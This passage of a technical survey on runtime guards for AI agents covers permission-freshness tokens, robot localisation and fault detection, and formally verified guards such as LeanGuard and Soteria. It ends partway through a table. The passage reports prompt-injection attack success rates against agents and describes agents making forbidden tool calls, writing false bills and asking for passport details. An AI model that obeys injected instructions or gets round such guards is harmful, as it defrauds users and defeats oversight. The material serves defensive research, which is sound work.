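OpenFGA, another open-source system based on the same ideas, has only two modes, one that may use a cache and one that skips it. Caching is off by default, so a new installation reads the database every time. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, updated in September 2026, describes a token like the zookie as still under consideration. For now, it suggests that applications record when each object last changed and skip the cache if the change is recent. The sample code reverses the two branches, so a developer who copied it would use the cache just after a change and skip it once it was safe to use.

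Project Kessel, which combines an inventory of resources with a permission service, can store a token with each resource so the caller doesn't have to manage the token. Its *Consistency model* describes a separate check for updates and deletions that always uses full consistency, so the developer can't accidentally choose a weaker setting. This seems a sensible design for a guard as well.

| System | Default check | Minimum freshness | Strictest check |
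|---|---|---|---|
| SpiceDB | Recent snapshot, usually within 5 seconds | Token from the application | Latest data when the request starts |
| OpenFGA | Database, or a cache if switched on | No token | Skips the cache |
| Project Kessel | Nearest copy, usually 100–500 ms behind | Token from the caller or stored with the resource | Latest data in the permission service |

Auth0's *Delayed Updates in FGA Dashboard using OpenFGA* explains that these delays can make a user appear to keep access for up to 10 seconds after an administrator removes it. It recommends requesting higher consistency to fix this.

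### Policy engines with a cached inventory

Gatekeeper is a policy engine for Kubernetes that checks requests to create or change objects. It can enforce many rules, such as requiring a certain label on every object, by inspecting the request alone. Other rules depend on objects elsewhere in the system. Open Policy Agent's *Replicating Data* explains that Gatekeeper keeps a cached inventory for these rules, which an operator sets up by listing the kinds of object to copy.

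One such rule requires every Ingress, an object that directs outside web traffic to a service, to have a unique hostname. The code in Open Policy Agent's *Unique Ingress Host* searches the cached inventory and reports a violation if another Ingress has the same hostname. If the other Ingress hasn't reached the cache yet, the search finds nothing and the request passes.

Google Cloud's *Use the constraint template library* warns about this failure in Policy Controller, Google's version of Gatekeeper. When the server is overloaded, the cache can go stale and the rule can "fail open". Someone who creates two Ingresses quickly enough can give both the same hostname. The rule may also go unenforced if the operator forgot to list Ingresses among the kinds of object to copy. *Troubleshoot Policy Controller*, also from Google Cloud, tells users to check for this.

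Missing data can also cause a false block. Some rules apply only to certain namespaces, which are named divisions of a Kubernetes system. If the cache lacks the namespace a rule refers to, Policy Controller enforces the rule and blocks the operation.

Gatekeeper can audit existing objects to find duplicates after they have been created. By default the audit doesn't need the copied inventory, but an operator can make it use a cache, and then it finds violations only among objects that have reached that cache.

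A token like the zookie would help if the first Ingress already existed and only the cache was out of date. It wouldn't help with two simultaneous requests, because neither Ingress exists when Gatekeeper checks the other. Handling simultaneous requests takes a lock or a reservation, like the one MasuGate uses for shared budgets.

### Attaching freshness to the protected object

An agent guard could apply the zookie's rule when it checks a copy of the company's permissions. In the onboarding folder example, suppose the personnel department restricts access to the headcount plan and then adds new figures to it. The department's software stores a token with the new version. When the agent proposes to share the plan, the guard requests a copy of the permissions at least as recent as that token, and holds the call if none is available. For a file that nobody has changed for months, the guard can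 use its ordinary copy.

A summary of several documents needs more care because each document has its own token. As Project Kessel notes, a single token covers them all only if it dates from the latest write to any of them. Zanzibar's zookies are deliberately opaque to stop applications from making up timestamps, so a guard might not be able to tell which token is newest. It could instead check the recipient's access to each document separately, using that document's token.

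The guard should probably check the latest permissions before the agent sends a document outside the company, even if the content hasn't changed. Zanzibar's rule allows a brief delay because a person who has just lost access could recently have opened the same text. An email gives that person a permanent copy, even of a document they never opened.

The guard also has to repeat the check during a long task. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that Zanzibar-style systems have no built-in way to handle permissions that change while an agent is working. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for teams of agents that ties each permission to a particular version of the policy. The software that runs the agents verifies that version, along with details such as the object and the destination, before an action executes.

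Human approval can make the gap much longer. Peng and Wu describe a spending request that waits for a person while other agents use up the budget. Unless the system has reserved the money, it has to check the budget again when the person approves the request.

Freshness can also depend on the agent instead of the object. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a system that keeps one version number for each agent and can raise it when that agent's authority changes. This helps when a company withdraws an agent's access to everything at once, because the documents haven't changed and their tokens would stay the same. A guard could check both the agent's version number and the documents' tokens.

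### Changes outside the service

A token covers only changes that pass through the permission service or that lead an application to request a new token. In a SpiceDB support thread, *Yet another question about ZedTokens*, a developer describes advertising campaigns in which anyone who manages a campaign can see the earnings from its offers. When the developer removes Bob from a campaign, the token stored with each offer stays the same because nobody has changed the offer. If new earnings figures then arrive from another system without a new token, Bob may still be able to see them.

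The developer found that checking the campaign first and then the offer would solve the problem. Another participant suggested storing a token at a higher level so that a campaign's offers could share it. Both solutions require somebody to know which objects affect an offer's permissions, and the system that supplies the earnings still has to request a token when it adds new figures.

A check also misses any change that hasn't yet reached the permission service, even if the check is fully consistent. Kessel records changes in its inventory first and usually copies them to the permission service within 100 to 500 milliseconds, but it sets no upper limit on this delay. A company removing someone's access could have Kessel wait for the copy to finish before reporting that the write succeeded.

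A token does not help when nobody records a change, as with the facts missing from Sentinel's graph. If a manager ends a lawyer's engagement by telephone and nobody updates the permissions, the newest snapshot still lists the lawyer, and a guard that reads it will allow the email.

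## How robots detect and correct a wrong estimate of where they are

A robot usually can't look up its own position the way a permission service can look up the newest list of viewers, even if that lookup takes longer. It has to estimate its position from wheels that slip and sensors that make errors. Roboticists call this problem localisation. It is the standard case of tracking a state that nobody can observe directly, and they have developed several ways to detect a wrong estimate.

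### Predict, then correct

Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2006), in *Probabilistic Robotics*, base most of their methods on the Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for every possible state. It repeats two steps:

Predict: bel⁻(*x*ₜ) = Σ *p*(*x*ₜ | *u*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁) bel(*x*ₜ₋₁)

Correct: bel(*x*ₜ) = η *p*(*z*ₜ | *x*ₜ) bel⁻(*x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the state at time *t* (such as the robot's position), *u*ₜ is the motion command, and *z*ₜ is the sensor reading. The belief, bel, gives the probability of each state, and bel⁻ is the belief before the filter uses the new reading. The motion model *p*(*x*ₜ | *u*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁) is the probability that the command takes the robot from the old state to the new one, and the sum is over all old states. The sensor model *p*(*z*ₜ | *x*ₜ) is the probability of the reading in each state. The constant η makes the probabilities add up to 1. DreamGuard's predicted and corrected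 states follow the same two steps.

In one of the book's examples, a robot estimates whether a door is open, starting with a probability of 0.5. Its camera gives a reading of "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. After one "open" reading, the weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for closed, so the probability that the door is open rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

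The robot then pushes the door, which opens a closed door 80% of the time. The predicted probability that the door is open is now 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95, and a second report of "open" raises it to 0.983. Thrun and colleagues warn against treating the door as open at this point. If driving into a closed door would have serious consequences, the robot has to allow for both possibilities when choosing what to do.

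### When a reading doesn't fit

A Kalman filter is a Bayes filter that describes the belief with a bell curve, so it stores only a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. It notices trouble through the innovation, which is the measured value minus the expected one. A large innovation matters more if the filter expected to be accurate, so the usual test divides its square by the variance that the filter expects:

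(*z* − *ẑ*)² / *S*, where *S* = *P* + *R*.

In this one-dimensional version, *ẑ* is the expected reading, *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the sensor's errors. If the filter's models are right, the score follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 3.84 for only 5% of readings.

Suppose a robot expects to measure 10.0 m to a wall, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the reading is 10.5 m. The score is (0.5/0.2)² = 6.25, which is above the threshold, so the reading is suspicious. However, even a filter that works perfectly will reject one valid reading in twenty at this threshold.

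The test detects a disagreement between the sensor reading and the filter's estimate, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The sensor may have measured a passing person, or the robot may be half a metre from its estimated position. *Kalman Filter Properties*, a set of lecture slides by Gustafsson and Hendeby, treats a high score as a sign of an outlier and allows the filter to skip the correction. Skipping it is right when the sensor has measured a passing person, but if the estimate is wrong, the filter discards the reading that would have corrected it.

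### How overconfidence protects a wrong estimate

The danger is greatest when the filter's uncertainty estimate is too low. Suppose the wheels have slipped, and the filter still predicts a distance of 10.0 m when the true distance is 10.5 m. The sensor's standard deviation is 0.12 m.

| Standard deviation of the prediction | Score of the 10.5 m reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 2.4 | The filter accepts the reading and moves its estimate to 10.43 m |
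| 0.16 m | 6.25 | The filter rejects the reading |
| 0.05 m | 14.8 | The filter rejects the reading |

A filter can later accept a reading that it would now reject, because it adds some uncertainty at every prediction step and so slowly widens the range of readings it accepts. In the middle row, if each step adds 0.005 to the variance, the filter accepts a reading of 10.5 m after six more steps. If its designer assumed that the wheels hardly ever slip, so each step adds only 0.0001, this takes about 250 steps, and the robot may have hit something by then.

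A filter can also become overconfident if its past decisions bias its estimate of sensor noise. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) studies filters that adjust this estimate as they run. If such a filter uses only the readings it has accepted, the sensor looks more accurate than it is, because the filter has already rejected the readings with the largest errors. The filter then lowers its noise estimate and rejects more valid readings.

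In 1,200 simulated runs of 120 steps each, this error reduced the estimated noise variance to about 80% of its true value. The filter accepted 91.0% of readings, compared with 93.9% when Or corrected for the selection. Every reading was valid, so all the rejections were mistakes, but the effect was modest. The corrected filter also had a smaller average position error, though the margins of error overlap.

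A guard that learned what normal tool calls look like only from the calls it had allowed would have a similar bias.

### Deciding which side is wrong

ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes how an open-source drone autopilot responds in flight when a satellite position disagrees with its own estimate. The filter that estimates the drone's position ignores a satellite position that is too far from its prediction. If the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, the filter resets its estimate to the satellite position.

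The autopilot also monitors how well the compass, position and velocity readings agree with the filter. If two of the three disagree with it by more than a set threshold for a second during an autonomous flight, the drone starts landing by default, though the pilot can still steer it. A high threshold lets a drone with a wrong position estimate fly further off course before it lands, while a low one can force a landing during an aggressive but harmless manoeuvre.

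PX4, another open-source autopilot, lets the operator choose whether to favor satellite positioning or other sensors. Its "automatic" mode is for flights where satellite positioning is expected to be generally reliable. Its "dead-reckoning" mode is for flights where the signal may be permanently lost or false, so it relies on other sensors, such as airspeed sensors. The documentation also describes what happens if the operator turns on satellite positioning during a flight and its reading differs greatly from the current estimate.

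| Mode | If the satellite position is right | If the satellite position is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The estimate moves to the right position | The estimate moves to the wrong position |
| Dead-reckoning | The filter rejects correct data | The filter rejects false data |

The right mode depends on which source is more likely to fail, so a drone over a farm and one near a military jammer should use different settings.

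PX4 can run several filters at once, each with a different combination of sensors, and use the one whose data is most consistent. A single faulty motion sensor then spoils only some of the filters. But the software can't detect a false satellite position when the drone starts up, because it has no earlier estimate to compare it with. Similarly, a guard that first fills its record from a bad copy has no earlier record to compare it with.

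### Recovering with random guesses

A particle filter represents the belief about the robot's position as a large set of guesses, called particles. At each step, the filter moves every guess according to the motion command, adds some random error, and weights the guess by how well it fits the sensor reading. It then draws a new set in which guesses with high weights appear more often. Over time the guesses gather around one place.

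If that place is wrong, the filter may have no guess left near the true position, and drawing again from the same set can't produce one. Researchers test this with the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone moves a robot that has already established its position, without telling the software. This is harder than starting out lost because the filter begins by assigning high probability to a wrong position. Real robots are rarely kidnapped, but Thrun and colleagues value the test because most leading methods couldn't be guaranteed never to fail, so a robot has to be able to recover.

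Their solution is to add random guesses when the readings stop fitting. The filter takes the average weight of its guesses at each step, *w*, and keeps two running averages of it:

fast ← fast + α_fast × (*w* − fast)

slow ← slow + α_slow × (*w* − slow)

The rate α_fast is much larger than α_slow, so the fast average describes recent readings and the slow one describes what is normal for this robot. When the filter draws its new set, it replaces each guess with a random one with probability

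max(0, 1 − fast/slow).

For example, suppose readings usually fit with an average weight of 0.8, and after a kidnapping the weight falls to 0.1. With rates of 0.1 and 0.001, the averages change like this:

| Readings since the move | Fast average | Slow average | Share of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.799 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.797 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.793 | 57% |

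One bad reading has little effect, so a person walking past doesn't make the filter abandon a good estimate. After ten bad readings, more than half of the guesses are random. If one of them lands near the true position, it fits the next readings well, and guesses near it soon make up most of the set. The fast average then rises, and the filter stops adding random guesses. The comparison also allows for a poor sensor, because readings that always fit badly lower both averages.

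Thrun and colleagues demonstrated this with a legged robot on a small football field with six coloured markers around it. After a referee moved the robot, the filter added no new guesses when the robot saw the first marker. It added many after several more sightings, and the robot found its position again. This version of the filter chose new guesses that fitted the latest marker sighting, which makes recovery faster than guessing across the whole field.

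Three filters were compared on data from a robot in a crowded museum. A plain particle filter lost track of the robot's position most often, and adding random guesses made this happen less. The best method, Mixture MCL, always generates a small share of its guesses, typically about 5%, from the latest sensor reading and weights them by how well they fit the earlier position estimate. It is harder to build because the software must work backwards from a reading to the positions that could have produced it.

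A plain particle filter fails if its sensor is perfect. When the sensor model allows no error, a guessed position that is even a millimetre off could not have produced the reading, so every guess gets a weight of zero. A simple remedy is to model the sensor as noisier than it really is, so that guesses near the truth get some weight.

### Checking the rest of a plan

A robot carrying out a plan needs a correct picture only of what the rest of the plan depends on. This idea goes back to Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described each action by the conditions it needs and the facts it adds or removes. A companion program, PLANEX, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described in 1972, monitored the plan while Shakey carried it out.

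For each step, PLANEX had a list of the conditions that would let the plan succeed from that step onward. For a robot that has to fetch a parcel from a storeroom and leave it in an office, the lists might look like this:

| Next step | What must hold for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the storeroom | The parcel is in the storeroom, and the gripper is empty |
| 2. Pick up the parcel | As above, and the robot is in the storeroom |
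| 3. Drive to the office | The robot is holding the parcel |
| 4. Put the parcel down | The robot is holding the parcel in the office |

PLANEX searched backward from the end of the plan for the latest step whose conditions held. If the robot dropped the parcel in the storeroom, it would go back to step 2. If somebody handed the robot the parcel on the way to the storeroom, it would skip to step 3. If somebody had taken the parcel elsewhere, no step's conditions would hold and STRIPS would have to make a new plan. A change in the colour of the office door would make no difference, because none of the conditions involve it.

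ShiftGuard's condition guard ignores harmless changes for the same reason, but it tests only the next write. A guard with access to the agent's plan could also detect that a later step had become impossible and stop the agent before it did half the work. Such a guard would share a weakness with PLANEX, which tested the conditions against Shakey's own model of the world and so missed any change the robot hadn't detected.

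### Finding a hidden fault in a spacecraft

Sometimes the condition that matters is inside a machine, and no sensor measures it reliably. In May 1999, NASA tested a program called Livingstone on Deep Space One, a probe then millions of kilometres from Earth. Livingstone was part of Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out the probe's activities without step-by-step instructions from the ground.

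Livingstone had a model of each component, such as a valve or a switch, that listed its possible states, including faults. It predicted the sensor readings from the commands that the probe had sent to its components. If a reading contradicted the prediction, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of component states that would explain all the readings.

For example, suppose the software switches on a device, but the switch's sensor still reports "off". If switches fail once in 1,000 uses and their sensors once in 100, a broken sensor is ten times as likely as a broken switch. If the device is drawing its normal power, the switch must have worked, so the sensor is wrong. A program that relied on the sensor would keep trying to switch on a device that was already running.

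During the test, engineers simulated several faults. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, detected that a sensor was giving false information, and switched to another way of steering when a thruster appeared to be stuck off. These successes show that the method worked in flight, but on faults the engineers had chosen. An unplanned fault, a timing error in Remote Agent's own software, halted the experiment partway through. Livingstone's models covered the probe's hardware, so they had no state that could explain this error.

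### Actions taken to find something out

Waiting for more readings doesn't always help. Thrun and colleagues describe a robot in a symmetrical corridor whose belief is split between two positions. The view from the corridor is the same at both, so the robot has to enter a room to find out where it is. They call this active localisation, because the software chooses movements partly to help determine the robot's position.

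A common way to value such an action is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

When a robot considers two positions equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Looking at the corridor again is not expected to reduce this, but entering a room that looks different from its counterpart removes all of it. In the earlier door example, when the robot has no idea whether the door is open, one camera reading is expected to remove only 0.12 bits, so the robot would need many readings or a better sensor.

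Entropy does not account for how the robot will use the information. If a robot will turn left whichever corridor it is in, it gains nothing by finding out which one it is. ERRAND's rule for rechecking stored facts is better in this respect because it bases the value of a check on the losses the check could prevent.

Active localisation also needs control of the robot, which usually has other work to do. A guard seldom controls the agent, but it can often run its own checks. For example, it could send a harmless update with a deliberately wrong ETag just to find out whether the service enforces conditional writes.

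### GLOVE: testing an agent's memories

Many language-model agents store what happened in earlier tasks and use it to choose later actions. If a website or building has changed since then, the agent is in much the same position as a kidnapped robot. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, present a module that compares these stored experiences with fresh responses from the environment. Each experience records a situation, an action and the outcome. After every action, the module does the following:

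1. It finds the stored outcomes of the same action in the same situation.
2. It calculates how often the new outcome appears among them. If the share is below a threshold, the outcome counts as a surprise.
3. After a set number of surprises in a row, it repeats the action several times from the same situation.
4. It deletes the old outcomes and stores the new ones.

If repeating the action is impossible or unsafe, GLOVE hides the contradicted memory and waits until the agent encounters the same situation again.

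One repeat is enough if an action always has the same outcome. If chance is involved, the number grows quickly. Yin and Du show that α repeats are enough to estimate the probabilities of *K* possible outcomes to within a total error of ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

α ≥ 2(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

With two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this requires 220 repeats. In practice, GLOVE starts with a few repeats and adds more only if the inconsistency persists.

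Yin and Du tested agents in a simulated online shop and on a frozen lake, a grid with holes the agent has to avoid. They let each agent build up memories and then changed the environment twice. In the shop, they changed which button completed a purchase, and on the lake they moved the holes. The table gives the success rate over 20 attempts for an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Environment | Memory | Before | After first change | After second change |
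|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop | With GLOVE | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Lake | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Lake | With GLOVE | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Other changes altered only the reward for reaching each goal, so everything looked the same. GLOVE raised GPT-4o's score on the lake from 50 to 97.5, but Qwen3-30B scored 50 with and without it. GLOVE can detect such a change only if some feedback reveals it.

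The checks can require many extra interactions. In the shop, an agent with a memory that gradually forgets used 128 interactions after the first change and 136 after the second. With GLOVE, it used 254 and 419. GLOVE added almost no interactions before the changes, so it adds them mainly when something has gone wrong.

GLOVE also did better than simpler ways of updating memory when every method had the same 310 interactions. On the lake, it completed 31 attempts, while the best alternative completed 18. One alternative always kept the latest outcome of each action. After the first change, it recorded that moving down from a certain square led into a hole. The second change made that move safe again, but the agent never tried it in 381 actions, so the record stayed wrong.

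This resembles the problem of the overconfident filter. Guards are especially prone to it because a blocked call never runs, so the guard gets no evidence that the call has become acceptable. Yin and Du attribute GLOVE's success here to its checks of suspect memories. However, their published algorithm starts a check only after the agent has taken the action, so it doesn't show how GLOVE would correct a memory about an action that the agent avoids.

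A guard can't safely copy GLOVE's main method of repeating an action to see what happens, since repeating a refund would pay the customer twice. The version that waits for new evidence is more suitable. On the lake, it recovered from the two changes at episodes 32 and 54, while the version that could repeat actions recovered at episodes 26 and 45. Yin and Du recommend human approval for irreversible actions and don't present GLOVE as a safety mechanism on its own.

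### What doesn't carry over to software

The tests for robots rely on a noise model, which software records often don't have. An engineer can measure a range finder's errors, so a half-metre discrepancy has a known probability. An orders database normally returns exactly what it holds. Without randomness, GLOVE's test just checks whether the new outcome equals the old one. Discrepancies are then easy to detect, but they all get the same score.

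Software states also often lack a measure of distance. A position of 10.5 m is closer to 10.0 m than to 30 m, but an order marked "shipped" is no closer to "paid" than to "cancelled". Even numerical distance can mislead. If the guard's expected refund total is 60, a ledger total of 60.01 is as clear a sign of a missed transaction as a total of 85.

Somebody therefore has to decide which situations count as the same. Yin and Du tested different choices in the shop. When GLOVE ignored product details such as colour and size, it mixed up different situations and used 38.8 steps per attempt on checks, and the average reward was 0.41. When it included some or all of the details, it used about 1.5 steps per attempt on checks, and the average reward was 0.68.

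Random guesses wouldn't help a guard either. They help a robot because a guess near its true position fits the sensor readings better than a distant one, so the filter can improve on it. A random guess at the contents of a company's database would almost certainly be wrong, and being close wouldn't make it fit the evidence any better. But the guard can often query the database and replace its record with the answer, which a robot can't do with its position.

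A guard could build a rough substitute for a noise model by counting how often each field changes between reads. If a customer's display name differs in one read out of 50, a change has a surprise score of log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. If an order's owner differs in one read out of 10,000, the score is 13.3 bits. A high score could prompt the guard to re-read everything related to that order. But a rare change isn't always important. If managers withdraw approvals as often as customers change their names, both changes get the same score, although only the withdrawn approval should stop a refund. The guard would still have to check, as PLANEX did, whether the change affects anything the action needs.

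## Proved guards and the match between model and world: LeanGuard, Soteria and ModelPlex

Robot designers expect their software's estimates to be wrong, so the software keeps testing them. Some guard designers instead prove mathematically that their guard applies its policy correctly. A proof can rule out many programming mistakes, but it depends on assumptions about the world, such as that the orders database is accurate or that the refund tool pays out only the amount requested. If an assumption is false, the guard can apply its policy correctly and still allow a forbidden action. Proved guards differ in how far they check their assumptions while the system is running.

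### LeanGuard: a proof about the decision

LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, takes a snapshot of the backend before each decision. It uses policies written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When the agent proposes a call, a trusted program called an adapter reads the backend, checks the call's arguments and works out the facts the policy needs. Text in tool outputs never counts as evidence, so an attacker can't satisfy a rule by writing "the customer has approved this" in an order note.

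A policy can contain three kinds of rules. A permit places a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds something that must also hold, and a forbid rules the call out whatever else is true. If *c* stands for the proposed call together with the adapter's facts and the history of earlier calls, then

allow(*c*) ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit *p* holds, every applicable requirement *r* holds, and no applicable forbid *f* holds. Because of the last condition, LeanGuard denies a call when evidence is missing, so it doesn't treat an order with a blank fraud flag as free of fraud.

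Rules can also refer to the past. "Previous" means that the last relevant event had a given property, "once" means that a matching event happened earlier, and "since" means that a condition has held ever since an earlier event. A rule can limit these to a time window, or to events involving the same customer or order. On DTap, for example, sensitive writes need a confirmation from the last ten minutes that covers exactly the proposed action and that the agent hasn't used before.

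Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy and history, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The agent therefore can't cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the adapter's observations match the environment and every consequential call passes through the guard. FORGE makes both conditions explicit, but LeanGuard's proof establishes neither. The proof would still hold if the adapter supplied yesterday's ledger. Even a snapshot that was correct when taken can be out of date by the time of the write, so a shop would still need a version check in the write itself.

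The proof also doesn't show that the rules express what the company wants. For the customer-service tests, a language model drafted 45 rules from written policies and people corrected them. A mistake they overlooked would become part of the policy LeanGuard enforces.

### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. For half of these calls, the model had skipped a required earlier step, such as looking up a flight's details before cancelling it. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran.

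That zero follows from the design, because the same rules decide which calls may run and which count as forbidden. The guard's effect on ordinary work is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard. With it, they completed 70.9% when each denial named the failed rule and gave a hint, and 68.9% when denials included neither. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% could be due to chance.

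A language model that judged the runs against the original written policies still found violations in 88 runs with LeanGuard and hints. Some of these verdicts were wrong because the judge couldn't see the backend. For example, it flagged runs where LeanGuard had correctly allowed roaming for customers who were abroad. Other runs broke requirements that nobody had put into the Lean policy. In a smaller group, LeanGuard's evidence was wrong, such as a recorded approval that left out the customer's payment limit. A language model had produced these approvals in place of a real confirmation screen. The proof was still valid in those cases, but the guard was applying the policy to a false record.

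The adapter also made LeanGuard block some calls that broke no rule. On τ²-bench, a fault involving the precision of prices caused 72 of LeanGuard's 1,702 blocks.

Sankar and colleagues gave the agents on DTap permission to read records but not to change anything. A direct attack sends the malicious instruction straight to the agent, while an indirect attack hides it in something the agent reads.

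| | All seven domains, no guard | All seven domains, LeanGuard | Telecom, no guard | Telecom, LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Most of the protection across the seven domains came from blocking useful actions along with harmful ones, since a guard that blocks every booking and payment also blocks the fraudulent ones. The telecom agents lost no useful work because their ordinary tasks rarely needed a write, so their results don't show whether LeanGuard can separate good writes from bad ones. τ²-bench tests this better, but the agents there weren't under attack.

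A single wrong block can affect much of a task. Agents solved 1,918 ordinary DTap cases without a guard but failed them with LeanGuard. In 992 of these, the guard had blocked a call to register a patient, and most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. Another 810 needed a write that nobody had authorised.

Across all the guarded runs, LeanGuard blocked 5,792 calls because it couldn't model their effects. Almost half were general shell commands, and 835 were stock orders without a price, which the guard couldn't check against a budget. Blocking these calls keeps the proof's conclusion true, but an agent that mostly runs shell commands could do very little under such a guard.

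In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false bill amount or a request for passport details, which a proof about tool calls doesn't cover.

### Soteria: checking a tool's contract after the call

LeanGuard's policy for DTap relies on 199 tool contracts, which describe what each tool accepts and what it changes. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that tests part of each contract every time the agent uses the tool. Each Soteria contract has a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number in the result.

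In Soteria, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language before the agent acts. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that on every path through the plan, each call meets its precondition, the plan can't get stuck, and the actions comply with the policy. If the checks fail, the planner tries again. When it runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

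Dafny assumes that each tool keeps its promise and uses that promise to reason about the next step. If the cancellation tool promises to return a cancelled reservation, Dafny treats the reservation as cancelled when it checks the refund. A wrong contract can therefore lead to a valid proof of a plan that fails in practice, so Soteria repeats some of the checks as the plan runs:

1. Before a call, the guard checks the precondition, and tests the policy against a log of earlier calls with the proposed one added.
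2. If the call passes, the tool runs.
3. The guard compares the result with the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition fails, the guard halts the run.

He and colleagues halt the run because a failed postcondition means the contract was wrong, so the plan's proof is no longer reliable. For example, if the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active and the plan's next step is a refund, continuing would refund the customer for a flight they can still take.

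Stopping can also cause harm. If the cancellation works and the refund tool then violates its contract, stopping the run leaves the customer with neither a flight nor a refund. When a run stops between two steps that belong together, a person or another program has to finish the job or undo it.

The postcondition checks only what the tool returns, so it passes if a tool reports "cancelled" but changes nothing. For tasks that involve files, He and colleagues added a rule that the agent must read each file back after writing it. Reading the files back would have revealed the missing folder in the Gemini CLI case.

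Soteria is also weak where the outcome of a call is unknown. Its published rules treat a network timeout as an ordinary failure, which the guard reports to the agent so that the agent can retry. The guard adds a call to its log only after receiving a result. A refund that went through just before the timeout would be missing from the log, and the guard could allow it a second time. LeanGuard handles this better because it records each call as in flight before the tool runs, and a call with an unknown outcome still counts towards any quota.

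Some of Soteria's policy rules depend on old observations as well. One rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only if an earlier check found that the passenger hadn't flown, but it doesn't limit how old that check can be. If the passenger flies after the check, the log still satisfies the rule. A fresh snapshot like LeanGuard's would reveal the change if the airline's database was up to date.

### What Soteria's tests measured

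He and colleagues ran four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks and compared Soteria with three other guards and with no guard. Soteria had no policy violations. The next table gives the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without a violation.

| Benchmark | Best result without Soteria | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail customer service | 46.5% | 90.4% |
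| Files, documents and terminal commands | 11.6% | 18.6% |

These large gains suggest that a good plan helps an agent both follow rules and finish its work. In one retail task without Soteria, Opus collected everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. The plan specified which action to take.

Soteria's advantage is less certain for GPT-5.4-mini. The model succeeded on 60% of the airline tasks with Soteria and 50% with the best alternative, a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec. He and colleagues repeated the test five times, with three planning attempts instead of eight to save money. The averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

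Soteria had zero violations, as did LeanGuard, partly because each used the same rules to block calls and to count violations. He et al. also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so even careful authors had not written the policy correctly at first.

A more useful comparison tested verified plans without runtime checks. On the 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the runtime guard removed them all. Some plans were only partly verified, and an agent can also depart from a plan that Dafny has fully verified.

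The tests provide little evidence about the halt after a broken contract. The benchmarks' tools presumably behaved as described, so the guard would rarely have needed to stop.

### ModelPlex: checking that the world still fits the model

Engineers who write proofs about physical machines have worked on this problem for longer. They prove properties of a mathematical model of the machine, but a real valve can stick or leak in ways the model leaves out. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to turn a model already proved safe into a test that checks whether each observed step of the real machine is one the model allows.

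Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let *x* be the current amount of water, *m* the maximum, and ε the longest time between two runs of the controller. At each run, the controller measures *x* and chooses a flow *f* that satisfies

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε.

A negative flow drains the tank. The model assumes that the water level changes at exactly the rate *f*. Filling for at most ε seconds at a rate of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε raises the level by at most *m* − *x*, so the tank never overflows in the model.

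The real controller may be a complicated program that nobody has proved correct, and the real water may not follow the model. ModelPlex therefore compares each reading with the next. If the reading changes from *x* to *x*⁺ after *t* seconds, all of the following must hold:

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *ft*, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0, and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller should run at least every 2 seconds, and the current reading is 6 litres. The highest permitted flow is (10 − 6)/2 = 2 litres per second.

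| What happens | What the model allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
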